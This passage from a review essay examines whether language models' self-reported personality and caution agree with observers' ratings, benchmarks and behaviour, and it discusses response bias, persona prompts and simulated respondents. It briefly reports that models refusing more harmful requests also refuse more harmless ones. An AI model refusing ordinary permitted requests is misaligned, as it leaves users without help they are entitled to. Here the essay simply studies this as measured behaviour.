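We can conclude very little from the results for Responsiveness and Boldness, because the data are compatible with agreement as good as that between people's self-ratings and their friends' ratings of them. For Deference, the highest agreement compatible with the data is lower, but the ratings are so noisy that this result isn't a strong test of the self-reports.

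Guardedness is the most convincing case of disagreement, though the limit of .21 is somewhat too low. Contreras obtained the intervals by repeatedly resampling the 25 models. The standard formula for a correlation gives a wider interval for Guardedness and a corrected limit of about .35, or about .47 if the 25 models count as only 17 independent ones. Strong agreement between self-reported and observed caution is therefore very unlikely in these models, but weak or moderate agreement remains possible.

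The average over all five scales is more precise than any single one. The upper end of its interval is .18, or about .28 after correction for noise. Statistical effects therefore probably explain part of the difference between models and people, but correcting for them does not raise the average to good agreement.

### Chatbots with built-in personalities

A researcher who suspects that assistants are too alike can use prompts to make them differ, which also solves the problem of sample size. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots from one model, GPT-4o. Each prompt used five adjectives, each modified by "extremely", to set one Big Five trait high or low, and did not specify the other four. Each chatbot also received instructions for one of five tasks, such as planning a trip or conducting a job interview.

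Each chatbot filled in three personality questionnaires, then worked through its task with one of 500 paid participants, who afterwards rated its personality on a short questionnaire. The table shows how strongly the chatbots' self-reports, averaged over the three questionnaires, correlated with the participants' ratings.

| Trait | All tasks | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .58 | .54 (job interview) | .60 (travel planning) |
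| Neuroticism | .33 | .13 (social support) | .49 (travel planning) |
| Conscientiousness | .25 | −.03 (social support) | .47 (public service) |
| Openness | .23 | .14 (guided learning) | .33 (travel planning) |
| Extraversion | .20 | .03 (social support) | .40 (public service) |

The five overall correlations average about .32, close to the .36 that Zou and colleagues cite for agreement between people's self-ratings and other people's ratings of them. But one would expect much higher agreement for the chatbots, because their prompts were designed to produce extreme differences in personality, such as extremely sociable and extremely withdrawn versions.

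Noise explains some of the shortfall, because only one user rated each chatbot. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025), which used LLM agents as observers of other agents, found that averaging ratings from more observers improved reliability, up to about five to seven observers. In Contreras's study, the reliability of a single human rating was between .18 and .43. If the users' ratings were similarly noisy, even perfect self-reports would correlate with them at only about .42 to .66.

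Averages over groups of chatbots are less affected by noise, and they still show a large discrepancy between self-ratings and user ratings. In the guided-learning task, where a chatbot helps someone understand a difficult topic, the chatbots designed to be very conscientious rated their own conscientiousness 4.96 out of 5 on average, and those designed to be very unconscientious rated theirs 1.09. Users rated the two groups 4.20 and 4.17. The task instructions may have made all of these chatbots seem organised, whatever their personality prompts said. If so, the task restricted the range of their behaviour, while their questionnaire answers still reflected the full range of the prompts.

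Self-reports were also poor predictors of whether people liked using a chatbot. Their highest correlation with user-experience scores was .19, while users' ratings of the chatbot's personality reached .76. That comparison is biased toward the users' ratings, because the same person rated both the personality and the experience in one sitting.

### Simulated users whose scores agree

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) obtained much higher agreement in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*. A user simulator is a language model that plays a particular person, for example to test a chat assistant without recruiting real users. Four models played 75 well-known people and fictional characters, and 200 anonymous users whose personas were each inferred from a single chat log.

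The researchers measured six narrow traits, such as assertiveness and respectfulness, by three methods. The first was a standard self-report questionnaire. In the second, the simulator chose between courses of action in thirty everyday situations, and each option had a fixed score. In the third, it answered open questions about things the character had done, and an LLM judge scored the answers.

For the well-known characters, scores for the same trait by different methods correlated at .73 on average. For every combination of model and type of character description, the study then tested each trait and pair of methods separately against Campbell and Fiske's criterion for convergent validity and their first two criteria for discriminant validity. The scores met all three criteria in 68 per cent of these tests. For the anonymous users from the two chat collections, the average correlations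 were .69 and .61, and the pass rates were 75 and 63 per cent.

Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, but creative imagination usually failed. Its same-trait correlation exceeded the correlations between different traits within one method in only 18 per cent of tests on the well-known characters. Most of its apparent agreement could therefore be method variance.

### Why the two studies differ

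The two studies disagree partly because they used different judges. In the simulator study, a fixed scoring key or an LLM produced every score, whereas Zou and colleagues asked people. Contreras's results for Responsiveness suggest that LLM judges can agree with self-reports where people do not. Replacing the simulator study's LLM judge with two other LLMs gave nearly the same results, but this cannot rule out a bias that all three share.

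The situations also differed. Zhang and colleagues' simulators answered separate questions, each written to bring out a particular trait. The open questions asked the character to recount its own behaviour, which is close to another self-report. Zou's chatbots had to complete a task with a person who could change the subject or ask for something unexpected, and much of what they wrote depended on the task.

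The simulator's scores may also have agreed because all three methods used the same character description. If a prompt says that a character is rude, a model can produce a rude questionnaire answer, a rude choice and a story about being rude from that one sentence. Agreement between the methods then shows that the model used the prompt consistently, but not that it has a trait of its own or that the portrayal is accurate.

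The study contains evidence for this explanation. One type of prompt stated the character's traits outright, using scores from a website where fans vote on the personalities of famous people and characters. Under these prompts, the behavioural scores matched the self-reports most closely (.92). The self-reports matched the votes at .95, so the questionnaire answers largely reproduced the traits stated in the prompt. When the prompt contained only dialogue or a summary of it, all three methods matched the votes much less well, at .38 to .44. The scenario choices still correlated with the self-reports at .68 to .81, so the methods could agree with each other about a character much more than they agreed with the public's view.

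Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model and prompt for both measures may inflate their correlations, and they present the method as a check on internal consistency. They also tested whether a character's scenario choices matched its own self-report better than any of the other 74 characters' self-reports. They did in 15 per cent of cases, against about 1 per cent expected by chance. A general response style would not explain this character-specific agreement, but the shared prompt would, because each character has its own prompt.

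However, a shared prompt does not guarantee agreement. Zou's chatbots also had the same personality prompt in the questionnaire and in the conversation, yet on most traits the users' ratings followed the self-reports only weakly. Agreeableness was the exception, and respectfulness, a component of agreeableness, was also among the strongest traits in the simulator study. A rude or friendly tone can appear in almost any reply. Emotional volatility showed good agreement in the simulator study, but self-reported neuroticism, the broader trait it belongs to, correlated at only .33 with users' ratings, perhaps because a task such as planning a holiday offers few occasions for volatility to show.

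As in the earlier experiments with persona prompts, neither result shows how accurately assistants without such a prompt describe themselves.

### Agreement among AI benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standardised tests developers use to compare models, allow a comparison without self-description. Desai and colleagues ran 56 of them on 53 models from 31 families. They excluded four benchmarks on which the best model scored hardly better than the median one, which removed the clearest cases of range restriction. They excluded four more because of formatting problems. To allow for related models, they resampled whole families when calculating uncertainty.

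Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, usually ranked the models similarly. A moderately sized sample of related models can therefore show strong convergence. But convergence is easier to find for capability, because the models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters and differed enormously in ability. Reasoning benchmarks also correlated about as strongly with knowledge benchmarks as with each other, so one general ability may account for much of the agreement.

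Safety benchmarks agreed much less. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, pairs of benchmarks with the same label often had correlations near or below zero, though Desai and colleagues do not conclude that these benchmarks are badly made. Weak agreement therefore also occurs without questionnaires, between tests that record only what models do.

The scoring format accounted for part of the pattern. The researchers compared pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and calculated how well a shared concept and a shared format predicted similar rankings. Format had about twice the weight of concept (.28 against .14). When they grouped formats only by whether an LLM judge scored the benchmark, the weight of format rose to .53 and the positive effect of concept disappeared.

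Caution did show a clear pattern, in that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The two kinds of benchmark therefore measured a related difference between models. The sample differs from Contreras's, but the result is further evidence that chat assistants vary enough in caution for an accurate self-report to reflect it.

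## Do models lack stable traits and merely describe a simulated respondent?

If statistical effects do not account for the mismatch on caution, one explanation is that the models' answers were never about the models. On this reading, a questionnaire leads a language model to write the part of somebody who is filling in a questionnaire, and that person's caution has no bearing on how the model handles an awkward request. The argument has four steps:

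1. A model's answer to a questionnaire item is a likely continuation of the questionnaire's text.
2. A likely continuation portrays some respondent, because the model learned from texts by people who each had an outlook of their own.
3. Whatever determines this respondent's character need not be what determines the model's conduct in other conversations.
4. The score may therefore describe the respondent and not the model.

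The conclusion is only that the score *may* be about someone other than the model. Whether it is depends on facts about training and behaviour that the argument does not establish.

### How a model infers an author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) supports the idea of a simulated respondent with a toy experiment. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 generated encyclopedia articles, each consisting of ten propositions by a single unnamed author. A third of the simulated authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions.

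The articles this model wrote contradicted one another, but most were internally consistent. About 31 per cent fitted an author of the first type and 33 per cent an author of the second, while the rest fitted only the authors who believe everything. Andreas could read the author's type from the model's internal state halfway through an article with 98 per cent accuracy, although the training texts never stated the type. When he set that state to the average for first-type articles, the model produced first-type propositions 89 per cent of the time. Andreas cites a similar result from a model trained on 82 million real Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Changing that unit's value changed the tone of the reviews the model wrote.

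Andreas concludes that when a model is trained on such a mixture, beliefs belong to the authors it is modelling in a particular text, and the model as a whole should not be expected to have any. If someone inserted a questionnaire into one of the toy articles, the answers would be coherent and would help predict the rest of that article, but not the next one. Similarly, Kocielnik and colleagues found that, for most models, the agreement between stated intentions and behaviour did not carry over to a separate conversation.

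However, the toy model also shows a gap in the argument. Suppose one model learned from an encyclopedia in which 80 per cent of the authors were of the first type, and another from one in which 20 per cent were. A researcher who put the questionnaire into many new articles and averaged the answers would find more first-type beliefs in the first model. The first model's other articles would also contain more of them. The averaged self-reports would therefore rank the two models correctly, even though an invented author gave every answer.

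Contreras averaged thirty runs per item, so differences between the respondents invented in each run cannot alone explain the low correlations. For simulation to explain them, the questionnaire must also lead the model to simulate different kinds of writers than a request for help does. This is plausible, since people write differently in a survey than on an advice forum, but Andreas's experiment does not test it.

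### Role play without a fixed role

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chat assistants in similar terms. The text at the start of a conversation sketches a character, and the model continues the dialogue as that character would. Later text fills in the character or replaces it with another. At every point, many characters are compatible with the text so far, and the model doesn't settle on one in advance. Each new sentence rules some of them out.

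Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. A model playing the first part doesn't choose an object at the start. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and at the end it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a model that writes hidden notes could avoid this by recording an object at the start.

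The corresponding test for a questionnaire is to repeat it and check whether the answers seem to come from a different respondent. Contreras's models passed this test, but that may be because the text leaves little room for any other respondent. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), six models played patients and filled in a standard questionnaire on eating disorders fifty times. For five of the models, the scores typically varied by only 2 to 4 per cent of their average, and 30 per cent of the items received the same answer in all fifty runs under a given condition. These patients were wholly simulated, so a repeatable self-report does not show that the respondent is real.

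Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a language model has no authentic voice of its own and that a chat assistant is "role-play all the way down". Models could still have traits, since a lasting difference in behavior does not require a self. If a model plays a careful assistant in every conversation, its users are dealing with a careful assistant. Shanahan and colleagues concede that the difference between acting for oneself and playing a character who does becomes rather unimportant once the role has real effects.

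The paper also limits its argument to the base model, the network before any reinforcement learning. Chat assistants have been through post-training, which may narrow the range of characters considerably.

### Assigned characters that describe themselves and act differently

Studies that assign models a character provide some direct evidence that a model's self-description can differ from its behavior. *Stable Personas* (2026) assigned characters of differing intensity and collected both self-reports and observer ratings during the conversation. The models kept describing the character they had been given but played it less strongly as the conversation went on. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns, self-reports for high-intensity characters rose by 0.20 points, while observers' scores fell by 3.50. For moderate characters, self-reports did not change and observers' scores fell by 2.40.

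The self-reports of assigned characters can also drift. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) had the model Mixtral play a set of fictional characters and answer a values questionnaire as each one after various conversations. The researchers ranked the characters on each value and correlated the rankings between conversations. The correlations fell as the conversations grew longer, and the rankings also moved away from those based on Mixtral's answers without any conversation.

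Both studies show that a model's self-description need not match its behavior. But a character set by a prompt may be less stable than the default manner a developer has trained into an assistant.

### Six characteristics of personality

Other critics start from the definition of personality instead of how models predict text. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reviewed whether language models' answers to Big Five questionnaires show six characteristics that psychologists commonly attribute to personality traits. They conclude that the answers fully show none of the six.

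| Characteristic of a trait | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| It is an internal factor | Answers within a questionnaire often fit together, but they vary with the test format |
| It is stable over time | Few studies, with conflicting results |
| It is consistent across situations | Scores change with the wording, the assigned persona and the conversational partner |
| It differs between individuals | Some studies find differences, but most models give similar, socially desirable answers |
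| It influences behaviour | Prompts that assign a personality affect some tasks, but self-reports do not consistently predict bias, honesty or sycophancy |
| It usefully summarises behaviour | Items such as "I am the life of the party" do not apply, and models often refuse to answer |

This is a short position paper, and nearly all of its evidence concerns questionnaires. It therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that self-reports fail to describe models than to the claim that models have no traits. Zierahn and colleagues allow that models may have stable characteristics of a different kind, such as their writing style or how strictly they follow instructions, and call for research to identify them.

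In many of the studies cited as evidence on consistency, researchers told a model to be extraverted or disagreeable and found that its answers changed. These results show that the model follows instructions, which may be one of its most stable habits, but they don't show how much it varies when nobody asks it to change.

### The same questions in 250 different orders

The most detailed evidence of instability comes from *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, AAAI 2026). The researchers gave 25 open models, with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, a Big Five questionnaire and another on three darker traits, including narcissism. Each model answered the questions in 250 random orders, and another experiment used 100 rewordings of each question. They collected more than two million responses in total. In most experiments they turned off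 random sampling, so that differences in the answers came from the changes to the questionnaire.

Larger models were more consistent, but even in those with more than 400 billion parameters, repeated answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Rewording the questions made the larger models' answers vary more than reordering them did, although this comparison included only four models above 50 billion parameters. The team also rewrote items to suit a chatbot, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", but the answers were no more stable.

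The order of the questions matters only because the earlier questions and answers remain in the conversation. An account like Shanahan and colleagues' predicts this effect, since each answer narrows down the sort of person the model is simulating. The account also fits the finding that models gave more variable answers when they reasoned in writing first, because the reasoning adds text that the answer has to be consistent with. But the reasoning experiments used random sampling, and under any theory a long passage gives chance more opportunity to change the answer.

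A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. Trait scores average several questions (eight to ten on the Big Five questionnaire), which can reduce this variation. With nine questions, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.1 if the answers shift independently and 0.3 if they all shift together. The models in Contreras's study differed by up to 1.9 points in self-reported Guardedness, so variation of 0.1 to 0.3 could change the order of models with similar scores but would seldom rank the lowest-scoring model above the highest.

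Tosato and colleagues suggest that language models may lack the architecture needed for consistent behaviour, but their data do not support such a broad conclusion. They did not give people the same 250 orders, so the study cannot show how much less stable models are than human respondents. They also measured only self-reports, as they acknowledge, and a model might behave quite consistently even if its descriptions of itself vary.

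### Judging conduct without asking for a description

Researchers can test whether models have traits without using self-reports, by checking whether models differ consistently in what they do. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) had language models judge one another's replies to questions from Reddit. Two models answer the same question, and a third picks the answer that better meets a written set of criteria, such as criteria for kindness. The models that answer are not given the criteria, and the judge is not told which models wrote the answers.

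The method gives more weight to judges that themselves score well, on the assumption that a kind model is better at recognising kindness. If T_ij is the degree to which judge i favours model j, the score t_j of model j is

t_j = Σ_i t_i × T_ij

Seven people also judged replies for kindness. On average, a model's judgements differed from a person's about as much as two people's differed from each other, although some of the seven co-wrote the study.

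Chang and colleagues then combined five models with five prompts, one neutral and four that assigned a persona, such as a Taoist or a corporate assistant. They split the variance in the 25 kindness scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between the models' averages + average variance within each model

Differences between models accounted for 21 per cent of the total variation. The other 79 per cent was variation within models, which the study attributes to the persona prompts. Chang and colleagues take the 21 per cent as evidence that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

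That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. If the 25 scores were shuffled among the 25 combinations, differences between models would still account for an average of 4/24 of the variance, or about 17 per cent. The chance figure would be lower if the prompts affected all five models similarly. If these shared effects made up half of the variance, for example, differences between models would account for only about 10 per cent by chance, and 21 per cent would be stronger evidence. The published calculation does not separate these shared effects from the rest of the variance.

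The 79 per cent figure depends on the prompts the researchers chose, and five similar prompts would have produced a much smaller one, so it does not measure how little character models have, either. Actors also behave very differently in different parts, but that does not mean they have no personality offstage.

Another part of the study is closer to the definition of a trait. Chang and colleagues scored five models for kindness, without persona prompts, on three sets of questions: the Reddit questions, a set of moral dilemmas, and requests that volunteers had written for a chat assistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all three. The published scores give rank correlations of .70, .50 and .90 between the sets. With only five models, none of these is statistically significant, but the pattern suggests a moderately stable order. But Grok 4 rose from fourth on the Reddit questions to second on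 the volunteers' requests, while GPT-4.1 fell from third to last.

This and the agreement between Contreras's observers make it likely that models have some stable traits. The evidence for any particular trait is still limited, because few studies have compared the same models across many kinds of situation.

### Recognising a model by its answers

Self-reports can also distinguish models reliably. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires with 157 items in total. Each model answered every questionnaire five times in English and five times in Chinese, with each item in a separate request. The models differed by more than chance would explain on 19 of the 20 characteristics measured.

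The researchers then trained a program to identify the model from its answers. It was right about 84 per cent of the time on a repetition it had not seen, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. A program trained on the English answers was right for up to 78 per cent of the Chinese ones, and one trained on the Chinese answers was right for up to 73 per cent of the English ones. The models' profiles therefore do not depend entirely on the wording of one language.

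Differences in procedure could explain why these profiles appear stable when Tosato and colleagues found instability. Shao's team kept the questions in a fixed form and asked each one separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones. A model can answer consistently under these conditions and still change its answers when the same questions come up within a conversation.

A repeatable profile is not enough to establish a trait. The program could recognise a model from any peculiarity in its answers, even one that reveals nothing about its character. A trait also has to show in many situations, and two translations of a questionnaire are nearly the same situation. The result does count against the idea that models invent a new respondent at random each time. But training may have given each model a characteristic respondent that appears whenever it receives a questionnaire, and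 that respondent could have little to do with how the model behaves elsewhere. The models were also told to answer according to their usual stable tendencies, which a simulated respondent could do too.

The pattern of missing answers may be a small behavioural trait, since declining a question is an action rather than a self-description. Even after five attempts, 13 per cent of the items had no usable answer, ranging from 2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. The pattern alone identified the model in 67 to 78 per cent of cases. However, the count also includes answers in the wrong format. Shao and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether the profiles predict behaviour outside questionnaires.

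### Why the self-reports may still be about someone else

Observers can agree about how models behave even if the models' self-reports describe a simulated character. Suppose training has given each of 25 models a different tendency to refuse requests, but a questionnaire leads all of them to portray the same character, the responsible AI assistant of company statements and science fiction. The self-reports would then differ only because each model portrays that character a little differently, and they would not match the observers' ratings.

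EigenBench offers a small test of this. Chang and colleagues asked eight models to rate themselves from 1 to 7 on the same criteria that the judges used. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating for kindness but came third in the judges' ranking, while Grok 4 gave itself the maximum and came sixth. Across the eight models, the published figures give a correlation between self-ratings and judged scores of .39 for kindness, −.35 for conservatism and .08 for concern for the natural world. With only eight models, a correlation would have to reach about .71 to be significant, so these results are compatible with anything from no agreement to a fair amount. They also don't prove that the models are describing a simulated respondent. Three of the models gave themselves the maximum for kindness, so the self-ratings cannot distinguish between those three.

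Post-training could in principle connect the respondent to the model's conduct. In Andreas's toy example, a researcher could continue training the model on articles by first-type authors only. The model would then write almost every article as that type of author, including the answers to any questionnaire inside an article. Those answers would predict what the model wrote elsewhere because the same training would have shaped both, and the model would not need to observe itself.

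Post-training of chat assistants may work similarly if rewarding cautious replies also makes cautious self-descriptions more likely. Chang and colleagues evaluated a method that aims to change both replies and self-descriptions. It trains a model to prefer replies that fit a written description of a character, then trains it on reflective texts the model has written about itself. They compared six small models on how loving their replies were. The original Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score, 1426, while the version trained this way reached 1573, almost as high as the 1579 that the original achieved with the description in its prompt. The training therefore made the model's replies more loving even without a prompt describing the character. The comparison did not cover the model's self-descriptions, so it does not show whether they had become accurate.

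Training can just as easily separate what a model says about itself from how it behaves. A developer might reward modest answers to questions about the model, or teach it a standard reply about being careful, without changing how it treats users' requests. The third step of the argument is therefore not true of language models in general, and whether it holds for a given model and trait depends on how that model was trained. The most direct way to find out is to train a known habit into a model and then ask the model about it.

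## Are the instruments badly adapted to language models?

Even if a model has stable traits and can describe them, a questionnaire that doesn't suit it may fail to record them. Nearly all the instruments in this field come from human psychology, and four things could go wrong when a researcher gives them to a language model:

- Content: the items presuppose a body, belongings or a social life.
- Response format: a numbered scale records a habit of choosing one end of it.
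- Constructs: the traits on which people differ are not the ones on which models differ.
- Breadth: the questions concern conduct in general, while the task records one particular act.

Each fault suggests a repair. If a fault is responsible for the low agreement, repairing it should raise the agreement.

### Items about parties and belongings

The statement "I leave my belongings around", an example from Zierahn and colleagues' position paper, has no clear meaning for a system without belongings. Such items are common. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a Google Research study, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected 260 statements from standard questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They dropped 105 that they could not turn into statements about the advice a chat assistant gives, including some about bodily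 reactions such as sweating and others about social skills such as noticing that somebody is lying.

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) assessed five whole Big Five questionnaires for content validity, meaning how well the items represent the trait in the intended respondents. Items adapted for language models could reach an adequate standard, but the original items, written for humans, did not. The researchers then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

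Differences between models made up only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores on this inventory. If unsuitable content were the main problem, those differences should have been clear. Four of the five traits also correlated with one another at .92 or more, so a model's score on one almost determined its scores on the other three. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, those four scales do not measure different traits.

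Post-training may be part of the reason. The team found that models trained to follow instructions had more socially desirable scores than their base versions. If a model has learned to describe itself favourably, it will score well on several desirable traits at once. Shao and colleagues could identify most of their models from small, repeatable differences in the answers, so the 3 per cent does not mean that the models were identical. But method variance easily hides differences that small.

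Models may also already know the most famous questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025; a different group from *The Personality Illusion*) tested 21 models and found strong evidence that they had memorised popular inventories, including the 44-item BFI, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. New wording might reduce this problem, but a model could still recognise which trait an item is about.

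The concern extends beyond the Big Five. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz et al., 2026) evaluated tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans, and concluded that researchers cannot apply such tests to models without adapting them.

### Separating a trait from a habit of agreeing

A model may understand every item and still favour one end of the scale. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023) were among the first to investigate this, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They found that measurement invariance, which holds when a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in two groups, did not hold between people and language models. On a well-known 50-item Big Five questionnaire, models often agreed with both of two contradictory statements, a bias towards agreement that would be highly unusual in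 people.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, calculated how much of the difference between models comes from this kind of response bias. They gave 56 models two sets of tests that large samples of people had already taken: a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, and a collection of questionnaires and tasks on risk-taking. They describe each answer as a sum:

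x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait, b is the response bias and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for a forward-keyed item, on which agreement indicates more of the trait, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. The trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction.

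Over many items the noise averages out. The mean answer to the forward-keyed items, F, is then θ + b. The mean raw answer to the reverse-keyed items, R, is 2m − θ + b. Solving the two equations gives an estimate of the trait from half the difference between the means and an estimate of the bias from half their sum:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model rates statements about being careful at 4.2 on average and statements about being careless at 3.8, on a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2, or 3.2, and its bias estimate is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3, or 1.0. The model is close to neutral on caution but tends strongly to agree with both kinds of statement.

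A questionnaire with only forward-keyed items would give this model a caution score of 4.2. One with only reverse-keyed items would give it 6 − 3.8, or 2.2. A researcher could therefore make the same model look careful or careless by choosing which kind of item to use. Meyer and colleagues compared the two kinds of score for all 56 models and found that most models' profiles changed considerably more than the average person's.

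### Models differ mainly in how readily they agree

The correlation between F and R across respondents shows whether trait or bias differs more. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high forward mean will have a low reverse mean, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in how readily they agree, the two means will rise together. Under the model, bias accounts for this share of the lasting differences between respondents:

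σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + r)/2

The two variances are those of the bias and the trait, and r is the correlation between F and R.

Among nearly 21,000 people, the correlation ranged from −.69 for agreeableness to −.82 for neuroticism, so bias accounted for 9 to 16 per cent of the differences. Among the 56 language models, it ranged from +.61 to +.81, so bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent. Without the five models that answered every item with the same number, the correlation ranged from +.55 to +.74, and bias still accounted for roughly 78 to 87 per cent.

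Most of the models were open, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models were not reliably less biased. The ten proprietary models did better on the whole. Their typical bias was about the same as a person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice a person's on openness and extraversion. The figure of 81 to 90 per cent is therefore probably too high for the best-known commercial assistants.

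A high share for bias can mean that bias varies a great deal, that models hardly differ in the trait, or both. Both seem to be true here, since the models varied widely in bias but clustered near the midpoint of every trait. Removing the bias would give a cleaner score, but there may be few differences between models left to measure.

Sycophancy alone does not explain the bias, because it should push all models towards agreement, whereas some favoured agreement and others disagreement. Social desirability cannot explain it either. A model trained to present itself favourably would agree with "I keep my cool" and disagree with "I worry about things", which the formulas count as a difference in the trait rather than as bias. The half-difference therefore removes a habit of agreeing but leaves any tendency to self-praise in the score.

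Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items may not be exact opposites. Somebody can enjoy both company and solitude, and the formulas would count agreement with both as bias. A model could also misinterpret negations. However, people's answers to the same items showed strongly negative correlations, and leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation changed the models' correlations by at most .08.

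### Why a biased questionnaire looks reliable

Researchers often judge a scale by its internal consistency, the degree to which answers to its items rise and fall together. Response bias can produce this consistency without any trait. After the usual reversal of reverse-keyed answers, a forward-keyed item equals θ + b and a reverse-keyed item equals θ − b, plus noise. Two items with the same keying have a covariance of σ_θ² + σ_b², while two with opposite keying have a covariance of σ_θ² − σ_b². In a long questionnaire where a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the average covariance between items is approximately:

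σ_θ² + (1 − 2p)² σ_b²

The bias adds as much to consistency as a trait of the same variance would if no items are reverse-keyed. It cancels out when half the items are reverse-keyed, so only the trait can then make answers consistent across items.

Meyer and colleagues compared the proportion of reverse-keyed items with the average correlation between items across 29 instruments, counting each scale or task separately. The two correlated −.41 in people and −.95 in language models. On instruments with almost no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated .61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of reliability, was between .85 and .96, which most researchers would consider good. On balanced instruments, the models' consistency fell to about zero, while people's answers remained consistent.

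The pattern held in all ten ways of presenting the tests, including some that kept earlier items in the conversation and some that reversed the order of the answer options (−.83 to −.95). High internal consistency is therefore evidence that a model has the trait named on the questionnaire only if the items are balanced.

### The same bias in behavioural tasks

Tasks can have the same problem as questionnaires. A model that chooses between lottery A and lottery B may have a habit of choosing B. If B is always the riskier lottery, the model will look like a consistent risk-taker. The remedy, as with a questionnaire, is to label the riskier lottery A in some problems and B in others.

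Consistency disappeared on balanced tasks, as it did on balanced questionnaires, and in one task Cronbach's alpha fell to −.52. A negative alpha means that, after scoring, choices that should have agreed tended to go in opposite directions, as happens when a model always picks the same letter.

There is less evidence on tasks than on questionnaires, because the main comparison included only three tasks. In one of them, the position of the options also depended on whether the problem was about gains or losses, so a respondent that avoids risk with gains and accepts it with losses would appear to have a position bias. Still, the result is a warning for studies that treat a task score as correct and test a self-report against it, because a low correlation between the two can come from bias in either score.

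### How far bias could lower agreement with observers

Meyer and colleagues did not compare models' self-reports with observer ratings, but their formulas allow a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose that the trait part of a self-report matched noise-free observer ratings perfectly. After reverse scoring, the questionnaire score is θ + (1 − 2p)b, and its correlation with the ratings would be:

sqrt(σ_θ² / (σ_θ² + (1 − 2p)² σ_b²))

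With a bias share of 85 per cent, this gives .39 if no items are reverse-keyed, .64 if a quarter are, and 1 if half are. For people, whose bias share is about 12 per cent, even a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items would reach .94. Spearman's correction would not correct this loss, because it does not remove method variance.

Response bias could therefore explain much of the low agreement in studies with unbalanced questionnaires, but it explains Contreras's result on Guardedness less well. Even if that scale had contained no reverse-keyed statements, an otherwise perfect self-report would have correlated with the human ratings at about .30 (.39 times the noise ceiling of .78). The scale did contain some, so the expected correlation is higher than .30, but the observed correlation was −.14. With 25 models, chance alone is unlikely to produce so large a shortfall.

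A direct test would score models by the half-difference and check whether agreement with observers improves. As a fix that requires no new items, Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items, but they have not tested this.

### Traits found in models

Even a balanced questionnaire with suitable wording may measure the wrong traits. Extraversion summarises one way people differ, and models may not differ in that way. Contreras's questionnaire replaced human traits with habits of chat assistants, but its average agreement with human raters was still only .09. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) cites this result as a sign that the gap between self-report and behaviour persists even when the items are written for models.

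This is evidence that unsuitable constructs are not the whole explanation, but it does not rule them out. Contreras's scales describe how models' self-descriptions vary, and the models' behavior could vary along different dimensions.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) instead derives its traits from trajectories, the step-by-step records of what AI agents do in actual use. It combines many trajectories for each model and looks for behaviours that are stable within a model and distinguish it from others. A questionnaire about such behaviours would be a fairer test of self-knowledge, because the models would already be known to differ in them.

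### Broad traits and single acts

Broad traits predict single acts poorly even in people, so Kocielnik and colleagues compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. According to this theory, people's actions follow from their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Each question specifies a target, an action, a context and a time. For example, "I see myself as someone who is cautious" becomes a statement about intending to turn over cards carefully in this game.

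The specific questions predicted behaviour much better, but the models could see their own answers during the task. To remove that influence, Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the experiment with the questions and the task in separate conversations that shared only the temperature, the random seed and the system prompt. The table shows the average correlations within models. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one arrangement matched its behaviour in the other.

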